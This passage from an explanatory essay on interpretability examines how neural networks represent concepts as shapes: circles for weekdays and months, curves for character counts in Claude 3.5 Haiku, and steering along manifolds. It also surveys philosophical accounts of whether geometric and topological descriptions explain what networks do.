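So depth lets a network of a given size draw far more complicated regions, but it isn't strictly necessary, since Ergen and Grillo also show that two hidden layers can produce Betti numbers as large as we like if they are wide enough. The folding requires at least twice as many units as inputs, so it doesn't conflict with Ren and Lim's limit on narrow networks. The theorem doesn't show that training finds such folds, or that photographs and sentences form classes with thousands of holes. Naitzat and colleagues think no one can currently come close to determining the shape of something like the set of all cat pictures.

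The impossibility result for narrow networks is proven, but it applies to few networks in use. Transformers have wide layers, skip connections and attention. Ren and Lim suggest that the limit could still matter where a network squeezes its data through a narrow part, such as the small projections inside an attention head. The counts do fall consistently in small classifiers, but the fall probably reflects distances as much as topology, and it is a poor guide to language models. A classifier can discard everything except the class, while a language model has to choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens and keep information needed for later ones, so turning its data into a few simple blobs would be much less useful.

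Topology has therefore not explained in general why depth helps. Olah has also become more doubtful about the topological approach after trying it for a decade. In a comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), a post based on the 2014 essay, Olah wrote, "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it."

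## What shapes do concepts take inside networks, and do networks use them?

A language model has to track many things at once, such as the month in a sentence or the number of characters in a line. Researchers often look for the shape of one concept at a time instead of the shape of all the model's data together. For years, most of them expected the simplest shape, a straight line.

### Concepts as directions

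According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and an activation vector is a sum of a few such directions:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i and aᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most concepts most of the time. For a sentence about an angry cat, the strengths of "cat" and "anger" would be large and nearly all the others zero.

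If the hypothesis is right, there is an easy way to control a model. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* uses the example of truthfulness. We average the activation vectors for several true statements and subtract the average for similar false ones, which gives a direction from false to true. We then add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering, and it often works well.

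A direction suits anything that varies in degree, but it suits months less well because placing them in order along a line puts December and January at opposite ends, even though they are neighbours.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every concept lies along a line, and that activation vectors are sums of a few concepts. They disputed only the first.

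They count a concept as truly two-dimensional only if it doesn't split into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude split because they vary more or less independently, and breeds of dog split because only one is usually active at a time. Position on a circle doesn't split, because most positions need both coordinates and the coordinates constrain each other. For example, a point at the far right must be halfway up.

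They searched for such concepts with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector from only a few of their many directions because training penalises using many at once.

Engels and colleagues sorted the directions for the small model GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results. In three clusters they saw the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century arranged in order around circles. They first spotted these clusters by eye, and a score combining two statistical tests then ranked them 9th, 15th and 28th of the 1,000.

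The researchers then tested whether models use the circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the word "Monday", they moved the activation vector's position on the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts. Without that replacement, a second copy of the day elsewhere in the vector might have cancelled the effect. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the day around the circle changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did.

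GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems, about as many as it would have by guessing. A network can therefore arrange the months in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed account of a language model using a shape in its computation is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first put online in October 2025. In many texts, every line has the same maximum width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. The model receives only tokens and isn't given the number of characters in each. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten, including the space before it and the full stop after it.

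Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the researchers first found ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responded to particular stretches of a line, such as the 35th to the 55th character. Neighbouring stretches overlapped, which suggested a curve. The researchers then wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activation vectors for each character count. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among them. A linear readout also predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985), so an accurate linear readout does not rule out a curve.

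The calculation starts with the vector that the model looks up for each token, which already reflects the token's length. Attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, add up the lengths. Roughly, each head estimates how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiplies by the average length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output is almost straight, but the outputs of five heads add up to a curve. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more precise.

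At each line break, the model also stores the width of the line that has just ended, on a second curve. To find out how much room is left, it has to compare the two curves. Suppose both were simple circles, with each character taking up 2 degrees. Multiplying the two vectors unit by unit and adding up the products would give

cos(2° × (count − width)),

which is largest when the line is already full. If we first turn the count by 10 degrees, the result is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this. They turn one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

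This wouldn't work if the model represented both numbers by distance along a straight line. The same multiplication would give 45 × 50 = 2,250 with five characters left and 50 × 100 = 5,000 with fifty left, so a large result wouldn't mean that the line of text was nearly full.

The output of one head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets can. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary gave a randomly chosen line break a higher score than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time.

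Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. Deleting the curve's six directions made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly affected them elsewhere. Moving the activations to the point on the curve for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also used their account to build a kind of optical illusion. They inserted the characters "@@", which can mark a new place to start counting in records of code changes, into the aluminum example. This drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a much smaller effect.

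After finding one head that compared the curves, the researchers also used the geometry to predict correctly that there had to be others, because one head couldn't produce enough curvature by itself. The account still has gaps, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

### Steering along a curve

In May 2026 Goodfire began a series of posts arguing that curves like this are common and that following them gives better control over models. The company builds interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it published detailed papers alongside the posts.

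The first example is a small network that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls around in a valley. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged the activation vectors for each position of the car and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line between the same endpoints, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

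The straight line fails because the curve folds back on itself. The car looks distinctive both at the left wall and near the goal on the right, and the network gives these distant positions similar activation vectors. The predicted frames are better evidence than the correlation of 0.99 that Wurgaft and colleagues also report between distances along the activation curve and distances in "behaviour". In this experiment, they calculated behaviour from the same activations, by measuring how close each vector was to the average vector for each position.

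Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes the same experiment with the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along the fitted ring changed the model's answer from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and so on. When the steering followed a straight line instead, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and the model gave some probability to words that aren't days. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, where no day is much closer than any other.

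Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight steering moved outputs 2.8 times as far from the model's normal range of answers as curved steering did, on average across weekdays, months, letters and ages. In the reverse experiment, they chose a smooth sequence of answers, searched for activations that would produce it, and found that these activations roughly followed the fitted curve.

The way the researchers drew the ring partly explains this success. The ring passes through the average activation vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it isn't surprising that the model answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" at those points. It is harder to tell whether the stretches between the days mean anything.

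### One ring or seven points?

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested those stretches in the same model. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the later layers hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly halfway to the next. They also measured how strongly a small push in any direction affected the later layers. The effect was weakest at the seven days and stronger between them, and this pattern continued inside and outside the ring, like the spokes of a wheel.

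If the ring were continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent late Monday. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activations slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size away from the ring changed it by one to two hours.

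When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations mostly moved towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke, rather than around the ring to a point between the two days, which might also have represented the uncertainty.

I find this convincing for weekdays, although some of the evidence depends on low sensitivity marking where activations normally occur, an assumption that Gupta and colleagues acknowledge needs more research. It doesn't show that all feature manifolds are separate points, since there are only seven days, whereas a car can be anywhere on a hill. But neither a smooth curve through a few averages nor a topological test that found a loop would show that the network uses the points in between.

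### Circles that add

A network that represents months on a circle could find the month six months after August by turning halfway round the circle. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic do use circular representations to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

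To show this, they transplanted activations between prompts. When they moved the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. The transplants also explained some wrong answers. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had still computed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of the tests, but then failed to convert it to the right month.

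The model does the addition on circles other than a circle of months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model represents a number by its position on several circles, each starting again after a fixed number of steps. On circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, the number 17 is at positions 1, 2, 7 and 17. To add two numbers, the model adds their positions on every circle at once. For 6 + 8, the circle of 5 gives 1 + 3 = 4 and the circle of 10 gives 6 + 8 = 14, which is position 4. The small circles help distinguish neighbouring numbers, which are very close together on the circle of 100.

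Feucht and colleagues traced much of this to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons instead reduced it only to 86%. In *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin reports independently reproducing the readouts for the circles.

Steering gives weaker evidence than the transplants, because the transplants used activations that the model had produced itself. Feucht and colleagues changed the answer as predicted by moving the sum to a new position on the circles, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size. They take this as a sign that other parts of the model also contribute.

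These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who studied closely related models but intervened at a different point in the question. Their intervention moved the day's representation at the word "Monday", where the circle identifies which day the question is about. Feucht and colleagues looked at the end of the question, where the addition takes place, and found no reliable circle for the answer until several layers after the model had computed the sum. The model may therefore use the circle to identify the starting month but not to do the addition. An intervention can show that a network reads a shape without showing what the network uses it for.

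### One curve, many features

Sparse autoencoders can make curves hard to see. Describing a point on a circle takes at least two directions, and usually both are active. But training penalises using several directions at once, so the autoencoder may achieve a lower loss by learning a separate direction for each part of the circle.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data made of spheres, doughnuts and other shapes. Depending on how many directions they could use at once, the autoencoders gave each point its own direction, described the whole shape with a few shared directions, or used overlapping directions that each covered part of the shape. The researchers found this third, intermediate pattern in real networks. On a curve for temperature, for example, one feature responds to cold weather and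 another to extreme heat. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* summarises the results.

When an autoencoder splits a curve into several features, those features can look unrelated. Goodfire describes a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder splits it into 23 features, whose automatic labels include words beginning with "Port", the token "Horde" in games, and names for the parties in legal opinions. None of the labels is about rhyme. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found a similar problem with character counting in openly available models, where automatic labels often failed to describe what the features did.

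Goodfire's solution is to group features that tend to be active in related patterns and look at the shape each group forms. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the features and the curve are equally true descriptions. Their ten features specify the character count about as well as the curve does, but the curve makes the calculation much simpler to describe. They also say they wouldn't have found the curve without the features, since their first attempts, which used only readouts and interventions, failed.

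### Where the shapes come from

Networks could learn circles and curves from patterns in their data. Wurgaft and colleagues credit Karkada and colleagues (2026) and Prieto and colleagues (2026) with showing that the statistics of the training text reflect the similarities between days of the week and shape how networks represent them. For instance, "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days.

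A small example shows how a table of such similarities can produce a circle. Suppose each season has a similarity of 4 with itself, 2 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. The average of each row is 2, and subtracting it leaves 2, 0, −2 and 0. These are exactly the products we get from four points at equal distances around a circle:

| Season | Position |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1.41, 0) |
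| Spring | (0, 1.41) |
| Summer | (−1.41, 0) |
| Autumn | (0, −1.41) |

The table records only how alike the seasons are, with no information about time. A network that learned to reproduce these similarities would arrange the seasons in a circle even if it never had to calculate with them. The years of a century don't repeat, so 1900 and 1999 have little in common and the curve can stay open.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ask what the shape can tell us about the concept. They assume that each value of a concept has its own point, and that the similarity between nearby values depends only on how far apart the values are. They then prove that distances along the curve, though not necessarily straight-line distances, are proportional to distances in the concept. For dates, the step along the curve from 3 March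 to 4 March is as long as the step from 3 October to 4 October, however much the curve bends.

They also suggest why curves bend through more dimensions than they seem to need. Let z run from 0 at the start of a century to 1 at the end. If z is represented along a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or only fall as z increases, so it can't respond most to the middle of the century. If the curve has the coordinates z and z², the linear readout z − z² peaks at z = ½. Gurnee and colleagues add that bending keeps neighbouring values distinguishable. On a plain circle with 2 degrees per character, neighbouring character counts would be only 0.035 of a radius apart. Bending the curve through more dimensions moves them farther apart without making the vectors longer.

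Statistics of the training text can't explain every shape. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama the words from a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid, and moving the activations along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted column but not the row. The model must have built this shape from the prompt, since the grid didn't exist before the experiment.

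### Reasons for doubt

How circular a concept's representation looks depends partly on which directions are plotted. Engels and colleagues usually plotted the second and third directions of greatest variance because the circles were clearest there. The first direction reflected how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape is more like a cone. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's day and month circles in three dimensions and found that they also weave up and down.

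However, the order of the days isn't an artefact of the plot. Gupta and colleagues calculated the shortest closed route through the seven averages, using every dimension of the layer, and it always followed the calendar. There are 360 possible routes, so this is very unlikely to be luck.

Many of these findings are also compatible with a milder version of the linear hypothesis. A circle lies in a flat plane, so the activation vector can still be a sum of concepts, with some contributing a point in a plane instead of a distance along a line. The character count is represented on a curve, but the decision based on it can be made with a flat boundary. The dispute is mainly about how many dimensions one concept may have, and whether it is useful to treat neighbouring directions as parts of one concept.

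A more serious problem is how researchers chose the examples. We already know that days and months repeat, and Engels and colleagues searched their plots for known shapes such as circles. They say it is unclear why they didn't find more. Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the order of the values before they could fit a curve. Modell and colleagues removed pale, dull and ambiguous colour names, along with some outliers, before plotting their loop of colours. We therefore can't use these examples to estimate how many concepts have a curved representation, although these choices don't make the shapes false.

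Goodfire's automatic search is a partial answer, because it found a curve of slant rhymes that few people would have thought to look for. But Goodfire presents only some of its finds and doesn't report how many groups of features had no clear shape. Its steering experiments also leave out the behaviours that people most want to control. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, flattery and persuasion as untested cases, and it is unclear what values a curve for any of them would run through. A straight line may be enough for refusal. They cite a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues titled "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction".

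## Does a geometric or topological description explain a network?

The shape of a network's activations could be reliably linked to what the network does without affecting it. A falling barometer similarly predicts a storm without explaining it, and moving the needle by hand wouldn't change the weather. Steering activations along the ring of weekdays counts against this possibility for one shape, but nobody has run a comparable test for most shapes.

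Philosophers disagree about what more an explanation needs. For example, a pendulum clock that runs slow in summer would have kept time if its pendulum had been shorter. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The heat caused the clock to slow by making the pendulum's rod expand. A full mechanism would also describe how each swing lets a gear advance by one tooth, and how the gears move the hands.

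Some counterfactuals hold for purely mathematical reasons. Dominoes that each cover two squares cannot exactly cover a board of 25 squares, because 25 is odd, but they could if the board were four squares by six. We can explain the failure without knowing what the dominoes are made of or who laid them.

### Kostić's four conditions

Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that topology can explain what networks do without an account of their parts. The argument uses four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. The fact that a is F topologically explains why b is G if and only if:

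1. a is F, where F is a topological property;
2. b is G, where G is an empirical property;
3. if a had been F′ instead of F, b would have been G′ instead of G;
4. the fact that a is F answers the question of why b is G.

In Kostić's standard example, an epidemic spreads quickly because the population is a "small-world" network, in which a few steps link almost any two people. If people had contact only with their immediate neighbours, it would spread more slowly.

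The third condition rules out the barometer. Rabiza says the best evidence that an account meets this condition is an intervention, but also accepts mathematical proof, simulation or well-supported reasoning about how the system works. The fourth condition concerns relevance, and according to *On the role of erotetic constraints in noncausal explanations*, an account can fail it even after meeting the first three. The same paper points out that we can replace the topological property in the first condition with another kind of mathematical property, so the conditions also apply to distances and angles.

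Rabiza's simplest case is Olah's network with one hidden unit, which can't separate two classes on a line when one lies on both sides of the other. Here a and b are both the network, F is the property of having one hidden unit, and G is the property of failing to classify the data. The third condition holds by mathematical necessity, as with the dominoes, so it doesn't need to be tested by experiment.

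Rabiza's version of the counterfactual, that a network with two or more units would classify the data accurately, is slightly too strong. A second unit makes accurate classification possible, but training might not find the right weights. A full explanation of the failure also has to include the monotonic activation function, as well as the number of units, because a single unit that outputs the absolute value of x is enough to classify the data. Its output is less than ½ for every point in the middle class and more than ½ for every other point.

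### Is width a topological property?

Rabiza uses "topological" both for patterns of connection in a graph and in the stricter mathematical sense. A layer's width is its number of units, which is most obviously a property of the graph. But width also sets the dimension of the space that holds the activation vectors, and dimension is topological in the stricter sense, because no continuous stretching or bending turns a line into a plane. Dimension matters in Olah's example because removing a point splits a line into two pieces but leaves a plane in one piece, since a path can go around the gap.

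So width qualifies, but only together with the arrangement of the data, which Betti numbers don't describe. Suppose we move the middle class to the left end of the line and put both pieces of the other class to its right. One class still has one piece and the other still has two, but a single unit can now separate the classes.

Some of Rabiza's better-supported cases are about graphs, and it is doubtful whether they show anything about the shape of activations. One involves graph neural networks, which take a graph as input. Given a graph of friendships, such a network might predict that someone will take up basketball because many of that person's friends play ball games. A method called CF-GNNExplainer searches for the smallest set of links whose deletion changes the prediction, and reruns the network to check. This meets the third condition, but the graph is the network's input. Deleting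 a friendship, like painting over the ears in a photograph of a horse, shows what the network responds to but not the shape of its activations.

Another case concerns the network's wiring. In 2019, Stier and Granitzer generated 10,000 networks with random connections and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. For each unit, they counted the steps to the unit farthest from it. Networks in which this number varied more between units tended to be more accurate. Rabiza thinks it plausible that a network with less variation would have been less accurate, because short paths make training easier and long paths allow more processing. But a trained network and an untrained copy can have the same wiring and very different activation clouds, so a finding about wiring can't explain anything about the clouds without a separate argument.

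### Which shapes make a difference?

Many of the studies that Rabiza reviews establish only a correlation. In 2024 Spannaus and colleagues used Mapper to draw a map of a text classifier's predictions for posts from 20 online newsgroups. Posts from a group about atheism and a group about religion formed scattered, overlapping clusters, and the classifier often misclassified them. The researchers suggested that posts in such regions were likely to be misclassified, but they didn't test whether moving posts on the map would remove the errors. The two groups share much of their vocabulary, which could cause both the overlap and the errors.

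Elhamdadi and colleagues (2022) applied persistent homology to the positions of points on people's faces, such as the corners of the mouth. They found that certain resulting barcodes regularly went with certain emotions, and presented this as a way to explain how a classifier recognises emotions. Rabiza objects that they neither changed the topological features nor proved that a change would alter the classifier's answer. Rabiza sees some support in the fact that moving the points changes the barcode. However, the explanation requires the classifier's answer to depend on the barcode, and moving the points shows only that the barcode depends on the face.

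The strongest experiment in the review concerns weights. In 2019 Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the small filters in the first layer of image classifiers tend to form a loop, in which each filter detects an edge at a slightly different angle. Networks with a clearer loop tended to generalise better. To test this link, they trained otherwise identical networks on handwritten digits, with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop of edge detectors, fixed to random filters, or left free to learn. When tested on photographs of house numbers, the networks with the ideal loop were substantially more accurate than the others.

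Rabiza concludes that adding the loop is sufficient to improve generalisation, but that nobody has tested what happens when a trained network loses its loop. A more basic problem is that the ideal filters differ from the random ones both in forming a loop and in detecting edges, so the edge detection may account for all of the improvement. A better control would be a loop of meaningless patterns, with the same topology as the edge detectors but no use for recognising digits. If these patterns didn't improve generalisation, the loop itself would not be the explanation.

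A topological description can also predict a network's performance without explaining it. Corneanu and colleagues (2020) linked units whose activities were correlated and used the holes in the resulting structure to estimate test accuracy without a test set, with errors between 4.6% and 8.45%. A developer could use such an estimate like a biomarker, but Rabiza classes the evidence as correlational.

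Rabiza accepts that most of these studies offer "candidate explanations" so far. One difficulty is that topological properties usually emerge from many other properties, so intervening on them changes several things at once. Some philosophers also object that the successful cases are really mechanistic explanations. Rabiza replies that topology can be what explains the result even when the explanation mentions causes and parts, and that different questions call for different kinds of explanation.

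Rabiza also argues that very large networks may be impossible to understand part by part, because every component depends on so many others. This is less convincing as a general claim now that researchers have traced much of Llama's addition to 28 neurons. Topology has a clearer advantage in generality, since Olah's argument covers every possible set of weights for a narrow network, while an account of a mechanism usually covers one trained network.

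### Explanation by mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain, step by step, how a trained network computes its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives four requirements for such an explanation. We can apply each to an RDM, the table of distances between activation vectors.

| Requirement | Meaning | Does an RDM meet it? |
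|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network itself, not the software around it | Yes, if the distances come from activations |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network | Partly: the activations exist, and the table summarises them |
| Falsifiable | It yields testable predictions | Yes, if someone uses it to predict distances for new inputs |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives an unbroken chain of causes from start to finish | No |

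An RDM does not meet the last requirement because it describes only one layer and contains no steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal explanations with statistical ones, in which knowing one thing changes the probability of another, as when ice cream sales go up with the temperature. An RDM that helps predict a network's errors would be at most a statistical explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, uses the same four requirements.

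Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. Getting the same answer isn't enough, since a child who counts on her fingers and one who has memorised the table both say that 6 + 8 is 14. RDMs could help a little with checking the steps. A researcher who proposes an algorithm could compute its intermediate results for a set of inputs, then compare the distances between those results with the distances between the network's activations at each layer. But networks that compute the same function can have different geometries, so the researcher would first have to decide which differences matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly say that any interpretation requires choosing a level of precision and a way to measure it.

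Geometry can also help researchers find the parts of a mechanism. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a trained network often matches a simple algorithm only after researchers transform its activations, for example by rotating them. A variable in the algorithm may then correspond to a direction or plane that involves many units. To change the variable, researchers have to replace a pattern across all of those units, which requires knowing the geometry.

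### When does a pattern count as a representation?

Many researchers use a pragmatic standard that doesn't require a full mechanism. They say a pattern of activity represents something if they can reliably decode it from the pattern, and if changing the pattern changes the behaviour accordingly. But *representation* has no single accepted meaning. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe three levels. The first requires a representation to carry information, the second requires that information to be in a form the system could use, and the third requires it to affect what the system does. They don't consider the later levels more correct, because different projects need different concepts. *Readout Representation* (2025), for example, defines representation by what can be recovered from the activity, whether or not the system uses it.

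The first level is so broad that, as Baker and colleagues point out, a person's heart rate would represent excitement. It also doesn't allow for mistakes. Suppose someone puts on glasses that swap left and right, and reaches for a cup on the wrong side. We would like to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is, but its activity still carries just as much information about the cup's position, in mirror image. The mistake appears only when we look at how the person uses that information.

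This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from a 2023 paper by Harding: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. To test for misrepresentation, we could give a language model a question about March and replace the relevant activations with those for April. If the model answers as if the question were about April, the activations have misrepresented the month. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar intervention on Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Changing the activations that carried information about the board changed its predictions.

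Even a successful intervention may not show what a pattern represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright strip next to a dark one. These cells could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or part of a texture. We would need pictures in which these features do not occur together to tell which description best predicts behaviour.

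Pohl and colleagues describe more precisely what an RDM can contribute. In their apple example, if s is ripeness, r is the brain's response and I(s; r) is the information they share, then

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s),

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r),

where H measures how much something varies. Suppose half the apples are ripe, which gives H(s) = 1 bit. The response has four equally common values, two that occur only for ripe apples and two only for unripe ones, so H(r) = 2 bits. The response always reveals whether the apple is ripe, which makes I(s; r) 1 bit and the sensitivity 1. But the specificity is only ½, because half of the variation in the response has nothing to do with ripeness. It could be noise, or it could reflect something else, such as the apple's colour.

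In an RDM, large distances between ripe and unripe apples are evidence of sensitivity. Small distances among the ripe apples suggest that the response ignores their other differences, which Pohl and colleagues call invariance. Brain researchers usually average responses over repeated presentations before calculating the distances, which removes most of the noise, so an RDM is a poor guide to specificity. It also can't establish functionality, the fourth property Pohl and colleagues consider, which means that the brain uses the information.

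### RSA as an idealised model

An RDM may still support an explanation indirectly. Kieval treats RSA as an idealisation, comparable to a physicist's frictionless plane. We could describe a chess game between two computer programs completely by listing the colour of every pixel on the screen, but it is far easier to predict the next move from the positions of the pieces. Kieval calls a simpler description like this a causal pattern if it allows good predictions and stays the same when small details change.

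On this account, RSA tests whether a brain and an artificial network share a causal pattern. If they do, researchers can easily alter the network and use the result to predict what would happen in the brain. They may ignore details as long as they have good reasons for leaving them out.

Kieval's example is a 2018 study by Martin and colleagues of objects that can be similar in appearance or in meaning. A hairdryer looks like a gun, but its purpose is closer to a hairbrush's. The researchers built one RDM from judgements of appearance and another from judgements of meaning, and compared both with RDMs from several brain areas. Activity in the perirhinal cortex reflected both kinds of similarity, whichever kind participants were asked about, which made it a candidate for where the brain combines them.

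Kieval's account describes well how scientists can learn from RSA, but it makes the inference look safer than it is. Dujmović and colleagues' network matched recordings from monkeys even though it relied on a small patch that the experimenters had added to the pictures. If researchers had used the network to predict what would happen without the patch, they would have expected the monkeys to stop recognising the objects. A high RSA score is therefore a reason to test such predictions, and whether the network explains how the monkeys recognise objects depends on whether the predictions succeed.

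### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

It is hard to tell whether a method explains a system when nobody knows the right explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying methods from neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers and game consoles. The chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions using circuits such as adders, which are made of logic gates, which are in turn made of transistors.

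Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip that recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These 385 belong to general-purpose circuits that one game needed and another didn't, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of them were "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

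An analysis of the wiring was also misleading because it sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found interesting structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording didn't test RSA or persistent homology, and a designed chip differs in many ways from a trained network. But their study is a warning to mechanists as well as to people who measure shapes, because removing a transistor is a perfectly controlled intervention that shows the transistor matters without showing what it does. They suggest that the results would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single operation. The studies of addition and line breaks in language models also concentrated on one narrow task, which may be part of why they got further.

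### What each kind of result explains

For each of the main kinds of result, we can again ask whether the output would have been different if the shape had been different.

| Result | What it can explain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | Why one network's layer can replace another's, if the match is perfect | Why either network gives its answers |
| Separability in the last hidden layer | Why a linear readout has to make errors | How the earlier layers arranged the classes |
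| Betti numbers | Why certain narrow networks can't separate certain data | How wider networks work |
| Curve or ring confirmed by intervention | Why the output changes when the activations move along it | Which parts of the network read it |

A similarity score compares two networks, so it can't explain what either one does by itself. Retraining the second network until its geometry was completely different would lower the score without changing the first network's answers. The score may itself need an explanation, such as shared training data.

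Separability comes closer to Olah's example. If no flat boundary separates two classes in the last hidden layer, a linear readout must get some inputs wrong, whatever its weights. This explanation of the errors is mathematical and holds for any network with that arrangement. Manifold capacity is less specific because it averages over many random groupings of the classes, so a low capacity doesn't mean the network must fail at the grouping it was trained on.

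Betti numbers have a similar use in Ren and Lim's proof about narrow networks, where one class enclosing another limits what such a network can do, whatever its weights. But Betti numbers usually don't determine a network's output. Stretching a cloud of activation vectors can move some of them across the classifier's boundary, which changes the network's answers but not the number of loops in the cloud. A network can also separate its classes without removing their loops, as Paluzo-Hidalgo's network did.

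The curves for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku meet the strictest standard best, because researchers both intervened on them and identified attention heads that compare them. The geometry is part of the mechanism here, since knowing which heads are involved wouldn't explain why rotating a curve helps the model compare two numbers, or why the same comparison would fail if both numbers lay on straight lines. The steering experiments on weekdays are less complete, because they show that position on the ring affects the answer but not which later parts of the model use that position, or how.
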